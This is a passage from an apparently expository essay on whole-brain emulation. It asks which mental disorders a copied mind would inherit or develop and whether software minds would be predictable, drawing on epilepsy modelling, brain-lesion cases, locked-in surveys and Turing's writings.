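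Addiction also has a chemical side. Neurons regularly exposed to a drug adjust to it, and withdrawal occurs when the drug stops but the adjustment remains. If the model included this chemistry, a copy of a heavy smoker might be in withdrawal within hours of simulated time. It would probably get through that, as people do, and still be liable to relapse. Whether it relapsed would depend on the laboratory, which could withhold simulated nicotine more completely than any clinic can keep cigarettes from a patient. Anyone who could supply it would have some power over the copy.

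Post-traumatic stress persists after the trauma because the memory and the learned fear remain, so changing the copy's circumstances would not remove the cause. The copy of a woman who survived a car crash would inherit her memory of it and her alarm at the sound of brakes. If the copy never heard brakes again, it might seem to have recovered even though the fear remained, and it could still have nightmares if the emulation slept. The simulated body matters too. A racing heart and a rush of stress hormones are part of panic, and a copy whose body produced neither might feel the fear differently, or less.

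Other distress depends much more on a person's current circumstances. A man may sleep badly because he owes money and his creditors ring every day. His copy would remember the debts and might keep worrying until someone convinced it that it was no longer responsible for them. It would then probably recover faster than the crash survivor's copy, unless months of worry had turned into a disorder that would continue even without pressure from creditors.

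### Models that reproduce a patient's own seizures

The closest existing test of whether a model can inherit a disorder comes from epilepsy surgery. About 30% of people with epilepsy don't respond adequately to drugs, and surgeons can help many of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start, if they can locate it. To help locate this tissue, a group led by the neuroscientist Viktor Jirsa at Aix-Marseille University builds a computer model of the patient's brain, called the virtual epileptic patient. *Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling* (Wang, Woodman and colleagues, 2023) describes the model.

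An ordinary MRI scan gives the shape of the patient's brain, which the software divides into regions. A second kind of MRI tracks water moving along nerve fibres to estimate how strongly the regions connect. The software then gives each region a set of equations, called the Epileptor, that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. At this point the model has the patient's anatomy but no particular tendency to have seizures in one place rather than another. Information about the patient's seizures comes from electrodes that doctors have already placed inside the brain. The software searches for settings that make the simulated seizures resemble the recorded ones, and regions with high excitability values are the suspected sources. The researchers can also delete regions from the model to see whether the seizures stop, which they call virtual surgery.

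In *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy*, Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues (2025) tried this on the records of 53 patients, who had 187 spontaneous seizures between them. About 60% of the regions the model picked out were regions the clinicians had also identified. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* gives the average distance between the two sets as 5.6 millimetres.

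Twenty-five of the patients had surgery. Among those whose seizures stopped, an average of 2.8% of the regions the model had picked out lay outside the tissue the surgeons removed. Among those who kept having seizures, the figure was 40.7%. We would expect this difference if the model had found diseased tissue that the surgeons left in place.

In one patient, a 29-year-old woman, the model implicated three regions, while her doctors had implicated two. The virtual surgery predicted that removing those two would reduce her seizures without ending them. After surgeons removed them, her seizures became less frequent but returned within weeks. Surgeons removed the third region in a later operation, and Jirsa told Physics World that she had been free of seizures in the five months since.

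This evidence is limited even for medical purposes. The group studied patients whose outcomes had already occurred, and 25 operations is a small sample. The clinicians and the model also used the same electrode recordings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. No one can directly measure where seizures begin, so Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, built 30 artificial patients to test such methods on.

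The group has since run a randomised trial, EPINOV. Its registration, in Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software*, lists 356 participants in two groups, with no blinding. According to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes, where Jirsa works, doctors in one group receive a report on the model's suspect regions before they decide on surgery, and the trial mainly compares how often patients have seizures a year later. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that recruitment and treatment had finished and that the team was waiting for the one-year outcomes. He presented first impressions at a meeting in 2025, but according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the evaluation phase is expected to end only in late 2026, followed by the analysis. In September 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues still classed the method as investigational in *Multimodal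 neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*.

The results are encouraging for mind copies in one respect, because a model of one person's brain can reproduce something of that person's disorder, sometimes in enough detail to suggest which tissue is responsible. But the model got the disorder from recordings of seizures, not from a scan of the brain's structure. In their 2025 work, the researchers start the search by assuming that every region is healthy, and the software revises that assumption using only the recorded seizures. To copy the woman's temper in the same way, a laboratory would need recordings from inside her brain while she was shouting.

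The MRI scans are also far coarser than the scans an emulation would use. In the most detailed version, each of 20,284 points on the cortex covers about 10 square millimetres, which contain several hundred thousand neurons. Zhao and colleagues report that conventional MRI shows no structural abnormality in 20% to 40% of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. An electron microscope might find abnormalities in many of these patients' brains, but nobody has shown that it would reveal everything that makes a brain prone to seizures.

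### A tumour that changed a man's conduct

The most striking evidence on antisocial conduct comes from people whose behaviour changed after something happened to their brains. *From Neuroscience to Law* retells a case that the neurologists Burns and Swerdlow reported in 2003, of a 40-year-old man with no known history of sexual interest in children. He began to collect pornography, some of it of children, made advances to his young stepdaughter, and was convicted of child molestation. When he later went to hospital with a headache, a scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that helps people restrain themselves.

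After surgeons removed the tumour, he completed a treatment programme and went home. About a year later the headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography. The tumour had grown back, and his symptoms subsided again after doctors treated it. Coincidence is unlikely because the behaviour came and went with the tumour twice, but this is evidence from only one man.

It is less clear what the tumour changed. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* attributes his conduct to a loss of impulse control, which may have exposed an inclination he already had. He had also propositioned hospital staff and seemed untroubled when he urinated on himself, which suggests a general loss of restraint. In *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, Joyal (2023) collected 64 cases of people, all but one of them men, who sexually offended against children after a neurological illness or injury.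 Joyal thinks such cases mostly reflect impulsivity or excessive sexual drive, and seldom a new sexual interest.

We can only guess how a copy of the man would have behaved. If he did have a hidden inclination, a copy made before the tumour would have inherited both the inclination and the restraint that kept it in check, and nobody watching the copy would have known about the inclination. A copy made while he had the tumour is harder to predict. His recovery suggests that the tumour had disturbed working tissue more than it had destroyed it. A neuron that a tumour has pushed aside may keep most of its connections, so a model built from a wiring diagram that left out the tumour might behave as he did after surgery. If the model also included the pressure and altered chemistry around the tumour, the copy might offend as he had, and there would be no tumour to remove.

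### Brain lesions and crime

Destroyed tissue is a simpler case, since an accurate scan would show it as missing and the copy would lack it too. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) describes 17 patients from the medical literature who began committing crimes after a brain lesion. The lesions were in various parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in all 17 patients.

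The researchers therefore looked for something the lesions had in common. They used scans of healthy people to work out which other regions are usually active at the same time as each lesion site. All 17 sites were linked to the same network, which includes regions involved in moral judgement, weighing up value and understanding other people's minds, but not those for empathy or cognitive control. They got the same result from 23 further cases in which the timing was less certain.

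This technique, lesion network mapping, is now in dispute. Van den Heuvel and colleagues point out that it amounts to one multiplication, Σ(M × C), where M records which regions each patient's lesion covers and C is a table of the connections in healthy brains. Because C is the same for every illness, a varied enough collection of lesions tends to pick out whichever regions have the most connections. When the team took lesions that had disturbed people's sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places, the resulting maps typically had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. However, the average correlation across 102 published maps for different conditions was 0.40, so the maps could still reflect substantial real differences between conditions.

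Michael Fox helped develop the technique and worked on the crime study. He and his colleague Shan Siddiqi reply that careful users also test whether a map is specific to one condition. Darby and colleagues did compare their network with those for four other syndromes. Van den Heuvel doubts that such tests can repair the method. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Voyles Askham (2026) quotes an outside researcher, František Váša, who thinks the truth lies between the two positions.

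A newer study with the same technique, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the matter. It gathered 61 lesions that had led to new aggression or related behaviour. Fourteen fit a pattern that seemed to involve motivation, and the other 47 fit one that seemed to involve disinhibition. The larger group included 25 patients who had reportedly committed crimes. But 29 of the 61 patients had also appeared in an earlier study of lesions and crime, and Darby was a co-author, so this is hardly an independent replication.

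An emulation would reproduce the brain damage whether or not researchers had identified the right network, so this argument doesn't affect how a copy would behave. It matters more to a laboratory that hopes to predict from a scan whether the copy will be dangerous. The cases can't support such a prediction. Researchers chose them because a crime had occurred, so they don't show how often people with similar lesions commit crimes. The crime study's researchers warned in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions criminal behavior* (2017) that many people with such lesions never commit crimes, that genes and surroundings probably matter as well, and that they did not know how predictive their approach would be.

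### Looking for psychopathy in a scan

Many researchers consider psychopathy a brain disorder because imaging studies have reported differences in psychopaths' brains, although most psychopaths have no tumour or lesion. According to *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias*, lawyers have presented such findings in court, including at death penalty hearings.

That paper's title gives a reason for doubt. An imaging study may test dozens of regions and find nothing in most of them. If literature reviews include only the positive results, the evidence will look more consistent than it is. The individual results certainly vary. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* covers 118 records, and among the structural studies it tabulates, one found increased grey matter in the amygdala and another found a decrease. Researchers often attribute an underactive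 amygdala to psychopaths, but that claim comes from this unsettled literature.

Even if none of these findings held up, psychopathy could still have a basis in the brain, and a copy could inherit it. The trait could depend on small differences in millions of synapses, which no MRI scan can resolve and which might differ from one psychopath to the next. The laboratory could then copy a psychopath faithfully and see nothing unusual in the scan.

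### Expected results by condition

Every entry in the table's last column is an inference. Each one assumes that the scan captured what the third column requires and that the original person had the condition when scanned.

| Condition | Likely cause | What a scan must capture | Expected result in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis | Antibodies that remove receptors from synapses | Receptor numbers, and how neurons replace them | Psychosis at first, then probable recovery; permanent psychosis if the model fixes the receptor numbers |
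| Thyroid-related depression | Too little hormone from a gland in the neck | The hormone's effects on neurons; the simulated body sets the level | Probably lost at a healthy hormone level, though memories and habits remain |
| Schizophrenia | Genes, development and chance; the mechanism is uncertain | Unknown; wiring and cell chemistry at least | Kept, and possibly worse if the model omits medication |
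| Addiction | Learned cravings, adjusted receptors and a supply of the drug | Synaptic strengths and receptors | Craving kept; withdrawal likely; relapse depends on who controls the supply |
| Post-traumatic stress | Memory and learned fear | Synaptic strengths | Kept, though it may show less without reminders or a full bodily response |
| Distress over debts or a bad job | Continuing circumstances | Memories and current beliefs | Likely to fade if the circumstances really end for the copy |
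| Focal epilepsy | Overexcitable tissue and its connections | Local excitability, which anatomy alone may not show | Kept if the model gets the excitability right |
| Antisocial conduct from a tumour | Interference with working tissue | Pressure and chemistry around the tumour | Uncertain; perhaps lost if the model leaves out the tumour |
| Antisocial conduct after a lesion | Missing tissue, together with the person's history and surroundings | The damage and the remaining connections | Disposition kept; conduct depends partly on the new surroundings |
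| Psychopathy | Uncertain; imaging has found no agreed signature | Probably fine detail throughout the brain | Kept, and hard to see in the scan |

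## Could copying cause disorders that the original never had?

A copy could also develop disorders that its original never would have. The scan might miss something, or the engineers might guess wrongly about what it missed. Even an accurate copy would live in circumstances that no human has experienced, possibly for centuries. Nobody has observed any of this, so the evidence comes from today's brain models and from people in partly similar situations.

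### Errors in the scan and the model

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has warned that the first copies might be damaged. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying flawed scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he also worries that there could be many of these "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure.

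The damage would depend on the error. Linssen and Koene discuss a map of a fruit fly larva's brain. Manual checks suggested that some synapses were missing from the map. Since synapses are thought to store memories, a human copy with missing synapses might have amnesia for parts of the original's life. The severity would depend on which synapses were missing and how much redundancy the brain has.

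Other errors come from running the model. A computer advances a simulation in small steps of time, and if the steps are too long, the simulated neurons start to fire together when real ones would not. Neurons fire together excessively in an epileptic seizure, so a copy of someone who never had a seizure might conceivably have them. Halving the length of the steps reduces the error but typically doubles the computing required.

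The computer must also store each synapse's strength as a number with limited precision. Linssen and Koene mention models that use only 8 bits, which allows 256 values. If an experience should strengthen a synapse by less than half the gap between neighbouring values, a computer that rounds to the nearest value will record no change, even after a thousand such experiences in a row. The copy could have all the original's memories and yet be unable to form a habit slowly.

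A brain can often compensate for scattered damage, but a modelling error may affect every neuron of one type at once. Patients whose antibodies remove NMDA receptors can become psychotic. If a model made the currents through those receptors too weak everywhere, a copy of a healthy man might be psychotic from the start.

People will be tempted to accept such errors to save money. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations at several levels of detail and price. They warn that the cheaper ones could predispose customers to mental disorders, including kinds "not found in nature".

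### What fidelity tests can detect

Linssen and Koene propose testing copies to decide how much detail a model needs. The woman with the bad temper would take a large set of standard tests before the scan, and her copy would take the same tests afterwards. The closer the copy's results are to hers, the higher its fidelity. The aim is to match her scores rather than improve on them, so if she were dyslexic, her copy should be dyslexic too.

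Some of the tests measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their signals vary, how closely groups of them fire in step, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others examine thought and behaviour. For instance, the N-back task tests working memory by having a person watch a series of letters and say when the current letter matches the one shown N steps earlier. The Stroop test measures control of attention by having the person name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. Testers can also ask about memories that only the original would have.

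Neither kind of test is enough alone. A failed memory test doesn't show which part of the model is wrong, and it is hard to tell whether or how unusual firing patterns would affect behaviour. Researchers also have less data from the original brain to use in the network tests, because nobody can record most of a living human brain cell by cell.

Engineers can check a copy without the original by running the same model again with shorter time steps or more precise numbers. If the copy's typical behaviour changes, the first simulation was too crude. This check would not reveal a synapse that the scan had missed, because both simulations would lack it.

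Slow faults are harder to catch. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests immediately after uploading, because a person's desires and personality may well change once she has left her body, and later results would reflect both that change and the effects of the new hardware. That is a good reason to test early, but early tests would miss a slow fault. Lasting memories, for example, depend on neurons making new proteins. A copy whose model left this out might do well on the N-back task, which requires remembering letters for a few seconds, but forget the entire day by the following week. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that a copy could suffer damage from running for a long time at too low a fidelity, and they call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

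Short tests can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a fault causes psychotic episodes at random, about once a year on average. Testers who watched the copy for a week would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if they see no episodes in n years, they can be 95% confident only that the average rate is below about 3/n a year. To rule out a rate of one episode a year with that confidence, they would need about three years without an episode.

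A computer that ran the copy at 1,000 times human speed would make this practical, because the copy would live through three years in about 26 hours. However, the testers would have no matching three years of the original's life for comparison, and if the fault did exist, they would find it by letting a copy become psychotic.

Even a long test can miss a fault that needs a particular trigger. Engineers often simplify a model neuron and then check that it still responds correctly to a chosen set of inputs. It may respond wrongly to inputs they didn't try, such as those it would receive during a sleepless week or after a bereavement. A polite examiner might likewise miss a change in the woman's temper by never provoking it.

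### Gaps filled by machine learning

Engineers will be tempted to use machine learning to fill in the values that a scan leaves out, adjusting them automatically until the whole model behaves as a brain should. But many different sets of values can produce the same behaviour, so the training may select a set that differs from the one in the original's brain.

Trained substitutes are most worrying when they replace the rules by which a brain changes itself. Researchers can measure in a dish how a neuron reacts to a signal within milliseconds. Observing how changes in gene activity and cell shape alter the neuron over hours or days is much harder, so engineers would be especially likely to use a trained substitute for those slower processes. The copy might seem entirely human for half a minute, because hardly anyone learns much in that time. Over months, it could become less and less human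 as it learned in ways that a brain does not.

Small errors can add up quickly if they all go in the same direction. Suppose the substitute rule makes one kind of synapse 0.01% too strong with each update. After 100 updates the synapse is 1% too strong, which tests would be unlikely to detect. After 10,000 it is 2.7 times as strong as it should be. Errors in random directions would grow more slowly. Real brains also have processes that bring overactive neurons back towards their normal level, and these would limit the drift if the engineers had modelled them correctly.

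There is some evidence that trained values can be close to biological ones. Linssen and Koene cite a model of the fly's visual system. Its makers set the unknown values by training the model on a task, and it then predicted the activity of neurons in real flies. The wiring diagram presumably helped by ruling out most of the wrong values. But the model covers only a fly's vision over short periods, so its success is only weak evidence that a trained learning rule would still be accurate after a year.

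A copy could drift without being ill. The woman would also change in ten years, and her copy might become strange but contented. The drift matters for safety because people would trust the copy because of the woman's record. If she had been honest for forty years, that would be good evidence that her copy would be honest if it learns as she does, but much weaker evidence if it doesn't.

### Would a mind without a body go mad?

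The writer Eli Dourado thinks that even an accurate copy would go insane. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, he argues that human minds evolved for life in the Stone Age and already suffer from modern food and days spent indoors at desks. Moving into a computer would be a far greater change. Engineers might provide the signals that a brain normally gets from sunlight, exercise and a suitable diet, but he expects them to overlook perhaps thousands of factors for each one they control.

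This is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't support Dourado's conclusion that copies "will almost certainly go insane". Most office workers are sane, even though the move from foraging to office work was also an enormous change. His figure of 15% for severe depression in developed countries also looks too high, since the American survey that Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite found serious mental illness of any kind in 5.6% of adults. Most plans for emulation include a simulated body, so a copy would lack only the signals that the simulation left out or got wrong, but Dourado is right that nobody has a complete list of the signals a mind needs.

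Experiments on sensory deprivation are the closest comparison for a copy with poor senses or none. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room with translucent goggles over their eyes and cuffs over their hands. Many found it hard to think clearly, some hallucinated, and most couldn't bear it for more than a few days. Expectation may have caused some of these effects. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe later showed volunteers a panic button, had them sign a release form, and put them in an ordinary room. The volunteers reported some of the same symptoms. A copy that had read Dourado's essay might likewise interpret odd sensations as the start of madness.

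The students still felt their breathing, heartbeat and hunger, so the experiments may understate what would happen to a brain model with no body. The experiments are much less relevant to a copy with a good simulated body and interesting surroundings.

A copy with working senses but no company would be in a situation similar to solitary confinement. Prisoners who spend a long time alone often become anxious and depressed, and some hallucinate or harm themselves. It is difficult to tell how much of this harm is caused by isolation, because prisons often isolate people who are already ill, and the cells are usually bad in other ways. Some of those other conditions would apply to a copy too, since it could not leave and its keepers would control all its contact with others.

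### Patients who cannot move

The most hopeful evidence comes from people with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a brainstem stroke. These patients are awake and can think clearly but are almost completely paralysed. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down.

*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their lives. On its scale, +5 meant the best period they could remember before the illness, and −5 meant the worst period of their whole lives. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 (72%) chose zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

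Depending on how the 103 people missing from the results felt, the share of those invited who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all of the missing people were unhappy, to 89%, if all were happy. Bruno and colleagues suspect that their survey overestimates well-being, partly because patients who left the relevant questions blank were in more pain than those who answered.

Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped. Four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reported on another French survey, from 2007, in which 55% of patients had an anxiety or mood disorder and 27% had thoughts of suicide. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed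 13 studies and concluded that patients' well-being was mostly reasonable, although between 27% and 68% had thought about suicide or euthanasia.

Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner and so been missing from the survey. Rousseau and colleagues followed the same patients for six years, which helps to separate these explanations. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of those in the second survey reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the severity of their disability at the start did not predict how they felt at the end. This favours adaptation, but the second survey included only 39 of the original 67 patients.

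These patients have lost control of their bodies but kept their senses. They can feel a hand on the arm, and they still get hungry. Most of the patients Bruno and colleagues surveyed lived at home and had a partner, and about half had recovered some speech. A copy might have the opposite problem: it could walk around in a simulated body, but the body would feel wrong. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people can lose nearly all movement without going mad or being miserable, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if the signals from the body were missing.

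The surveys also leave out anyone who cannot move even their eyes. A copy could be in that position if its speech or movement failed, and its distress might then show only in its neural activity, if at all. Sandberg says in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* that an emulation's existence might not be worth experiencing, or that it might be unable to express its wishes.

In these studies, recovering speech was linked to greater happiness, and devices that help patients communicate improved their quality of life. Yoshiki and colleagues add that carers tend to rate patients' lives as worse than the patients do. So a laboratory should give a copy a reliable way to communicate, and ask it how it feels before assuming it is miserable.

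### Living at the wrong speed

A copy could run faster or slower than a human, depending on the computer. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in detail what an economy of emulations, or "ems", might be like. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says he expects ems to typically run at 1,000 times human speed.

At that speed, the copy would get little companionship from ordinary people. If a member of staff took three seconds to say good morning, the copy would wait 50 minutes for them to finish. If the woman's sister took an hour to answer a message, the copy would wait six weeks. If the laboratory closed for two days over a weekend, the copy would be alone for five and a half years.

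The copy would need companions running at about its own speed, and they would have to be nearby. Hanson's *The Age of Em* explains that people can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. If the woman reacts in 0.2 seconds, her fast copy reacts in 0.2 milliseconds, during which light travels 60 kilometres. A message and its reply would both have to travel within that time, so the copy could talk comfortably only to others within about 30 kilometres.

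Its body would also have to match its speed. Hanson calculates that a body controlled by such a fast mind would naturally be about a millimetre tall. In a human-sized robot, the copy might decide to raise its arm and then wait what felt like eight minutes for it to go up.

None of this has to cause a disorder if the laboratory plans for it. A fast copy with a simulated body and a few hundred equally fast neighbours might be no lonelier than someone in a village. The staff could also slow the copy down for visits, or pause it between messages so it never experienced the wait. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg asks whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time so that it can take part in human society. The danger is greatest for a copy that somebody runs fast, alone and unattended to save time or money.

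### Knowing that one is a copy

A copy would also have to cope with its original's death and with knowing that a company owns the computer it runs on. Linssen and Koene call uploading a radical existential change and think it reasonable to expect that a person's needs and goals could shift. Any estimate of how many copies would become ill as a result is a guess.

Paranoia would also be harder to diagnose. A person who believes that strangers can read his thoughts and might torture him at any moment is usually delusional, but a copy with the same beliefs could be right. Linssen and Koene point out that outsiders could fairly easily access a copy's memories and mental states, and that criminals could infect the computer and torture the copy until somebody paid a ransom. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds. A psychiatrist would therefore have to judge whether a copy's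 fear was out of proportion to a real danger. Even a reasonable fear could make the copy ill if the fear never stopped.

### Two hundred years in 73 days

Over a long enough life, a small risk becomes a large one. If a healthy person has a chance h of developing a disorder in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − h. The chance of getting through t such years is (1 − h)^t, so the chance of at least one onset is

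1 − (1 − h)^t.

Suppose that h is 1% a year and that the copy lives for 200 subjective years, meaning years as it experiences them. Its chance of never developing a disorder is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so its chance of developing one at some point is about 87%. At 1,000 times human speed, those 200 years would take 73 days. Staff who examined the copy once a week would see it about once every 19 subjective years.

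The 1% is only an assumption, but the international survey by McGrath and colleagues provides a firmer starting point. Its results imply that a woman who reaches 36 without a disorder has roughly a 22% chance of developing one by 75, or about 0.6% a year. At that rate, the risk over 200 years is about 70%.

It is much less certain that the rate would stay constant. Most people who ever have a mental disorder have their first one when they are young, so the yearly risk falls during adult life. When the rate changes, the chance of at least one onset is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the risk added up over time. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, H never exceeds about 0.29 and the chance never exceeds about 25%, however long the copy runs.

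The risk also differs between people. If half of them have no risk and the other half have a risk of 2% a year, the average is still 1% at the start, but only about 49% become ill within 200 years.

The rate of disorders could also rise over time, because drift in a badly modelled learning rule would get worse, and the effects of loneliness might too. But a copy that didn't simulate the ageing of brain tissue should escape the dementias it causes. Running fast would also make some causes rarer in each subjective year. Human friends would still die at their usual rate in calendar time, so the copy would probably lose very few of them in the 73 days that a subjective year takes. Causes inside the copy, such as brooding or learned fears, would speed up along with it.

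The formula counts a single mild episode in two centuries as an onset. It doesn't measure how long the copy would be ill, how severely, or whether it would be dangerous to anyone. A copy that was depressed for only six months of its 200 years would have been well for more than 99% of that time.

### Growing old without a body

Hanson also doubts that copies could work for centuries, but because he thinks minds become less flexible as they gain experience. He told MIT IDE that an emulation would be useful for only about a hundred subjective years before it had to retire and run more slowly. At 1,000 times human speed, that century would pass in about five weeks.

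Older people may be less flexible because their cells have aged or because old habits and beliefs get in the way of new ones. We can't separate these causes in living people, because anyone with eighty years of experience also has an eighty-year-old brain. If ageing cells are the main cause, a copy whose model leaves out that ageing might stay adaptable for much longer than Hanson expects. If experience is the cause, a faithful copy would become rigid at about the same subjective age as its original. Hanson's prediction requires experience to be at least part of the cause. Nobody has had two hundred years of experience, so even detailed knowledge of human ageing would not show what happens that late.

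Rigidity could make a copy worse at its job, even though it is not a mental disorder. A copy that ran at human speed and held the same post for a hundred years might apply the standards of its youth to people born long afterwards. A copy that lived those hundred years in five weeks would have much less trouble with human society, which would hardly have changed, and more with a society of equally fast copies. In Hanson's scenario, most emulations avoid the problem because they are copies of people near their most productive years and run for only a few hours before they end or retire.

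## Would a mind that runs as software be predictable or free of error?

There is a reasonable case for trusting software more than people. A program does what its code specifies, and staff can stop it, return it to an earlier state and run it again exactly. A laboratory could keep a copied mind from growing old by starting it from the same saved state every morning. Processors don't get tired, and when one fails, engineers can replace it without losing the data.

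Suppose the laboratory saves the bad-tempered woman's copy when it is rested and calm, and starts every working day from that saved state. The copy would never start work after a sleepless night or hold a grudge from the day before. If most of the woman's outbursts follow bad nights, her copy would shout much less often than she does, even though nobody had changed the model of her brain.

The advantage is limited. A faithful model of her brain tires even though the processors don't, so by evening the copy would be as irritable as she is after a long day. Restarting it each night removes the tiredness but also erases the day's memories, so it can't learn the names of its colleagues. If the laboratory lets it remember, it will change from day to day as people do. Restarting also doesn't change its temper, which is part of the saved state.

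### A working machine and a mistaken person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing explained that a machine can work exactly as designed and still make many errors. He distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine's output means something false. His example of the second kind was a machine that types "0 = 1" over and over while every part of it works.

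For a copy, an error of functioning might be a faulty memory chip that changes the stored strength of a synapse. Engineers have ways of catching such faults. In his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Turing recommended that programs frequently test equations that should hold if the machine is working correctly, and stop when one fails. It is hard to see what equation would catch an error of conclusion. If the woman wrongly believes that her brother cheated her over their mother's house, an accurate copy will believe it too, and all the hardware checks will pass.

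If the woman tends to get 17 × 24 wrong in her head, her copy will too, even though the computer running the copy would do an enormous number of multiplications correctly to produce that wrong answer.

Turing made a stronger claim in the same lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was thinking of mathematical questions that no machine can answer correctly in every case. A machine that must never be wrong will sometimes have to give no answer. A mathematician in the same position tries new methods, and we forgive the ones that turn out to be blunders. The theorems behind this concern formal logic, so they prove nothing directly about judging whether a stranger is lying. But that judgment poses a similar dilemma, since nobody has a method that always works and an adviser who spoke only when certain would say very little.

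In a report the following year, Turing gave an example of a mistake caused by intelligence. The young Gauss could add evenly spaced numbers almost at once by multiplying their average by how many there were. Turing imagined giving him a list with 112 where the pattern required 111. Gauss might miss this and use his shortcut, while slower children who added the numbers one by one would get the right total. An experienced manager's judgement probably includes many such shortcuts, and a faithful copy would inherit both the shortcuts and the mistakes they cause.

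An emulation could also act in ways that no one programmed, despite the common claim that computers can only do what someone has instructed them to do. Turing agreed in the 1947 lecture that a machine which does anything else has made a mistake, but he added that a machine might be able to alter its own instructions, eventually beyond recognition. He compared it to a pupil who learns much from a teacher and adds much more by his own work. Similarly, an emulation's engineers write the rules by which neurons respond and synapses change, but the copy's experiences determine what changes those rules produce. It could come to hate one of the staff without containing any instruction to do so.

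### Deterministic but unpredictable

A deterministic program can be unpredictable even when it only repeats one line of arithmetic. For example, a program can start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.9216, about 0.289, and then about 0.822.

Suppose an observer knows the starting number only to within 10⁻¹⁰. If we write x as sin²θ, the rule turns it into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After n steps the error is about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰. It reaches the size of the whole range from 0 to 1 when 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁰, after roughly 33 steps, and from then on the observer's forecast is no better than a guess.

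An observer who knew the starting number a million times more precisely could forecast only about 20 steps further. Yet a computer that restarts from the same stored digits and does the same operations in the same order will produce exactly the same sequence for as long as it runs.

Exact repetition is possible because digital hardware ignores small disturbances. Turing remarked in 1950 that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In a digital computer, by contrast, a slightly high voltage still counts as a 1, so the disturbance disappears. But this protects only against changes too small to alter a stored digit. If a digit in the copy's state does change, the program carries the difference forward, and the difference grows if the emulated brain is chaotic.

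Unpredictable steps can still have predictable averages. For almost any starting number, a third of the numbers in the sequence will be above 0.75 in the long run, but nobody could predict from a rounded starting value whether the fiftieth will be one of them. Similarly, the woman's friends can't tell whether she will shout at three o'clock next Thursday, but they know roughly how often she shouts and what usually provokes her.

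### How far one extra spike spreads

The rule for x is not a model of a brain, so we need experiments to find out whether brains also magnify small differences. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a living rat's cortex that handles its whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike (a brief electrical pulse) from a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to.

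If each of those 28 produced another 28, the whole cortex would be firing within a few steps. Real brains don't do this, presumably because inhibitory neurons hold the extra activity back. *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* (2018) estimates that in typical cortical networks one extra spike leads on average to between 20 and 1,000 more before the effect dies out. In its model, each spike causes an average of m spikes in the next step, where m is slightly below 1, so the total is m + m² + m³ + … = m/(1 − m). An m of 0.95 gives about 20 extra spikes, and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

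A disturbance can die out in this sense and still change the network's later activity. In the simulated circuits of *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), one additional spike hardly changed how often the neurons fired, but within milliseconds the exact pattern of activity was completely different from what it would otherwise have been. *Synchronous chaos and broad band gamma rhythm in a minimal multi-layer model* (2011) describes a larger effect in a simulated visual cortex. It compares two runs of the same network that were identical except for one missing spike. By the end of the second oscillation, both the timing of individual spikes and the activity of the whole population had diverged. How much a small change affects activity at the larger scale therefore seems to depend on the network.

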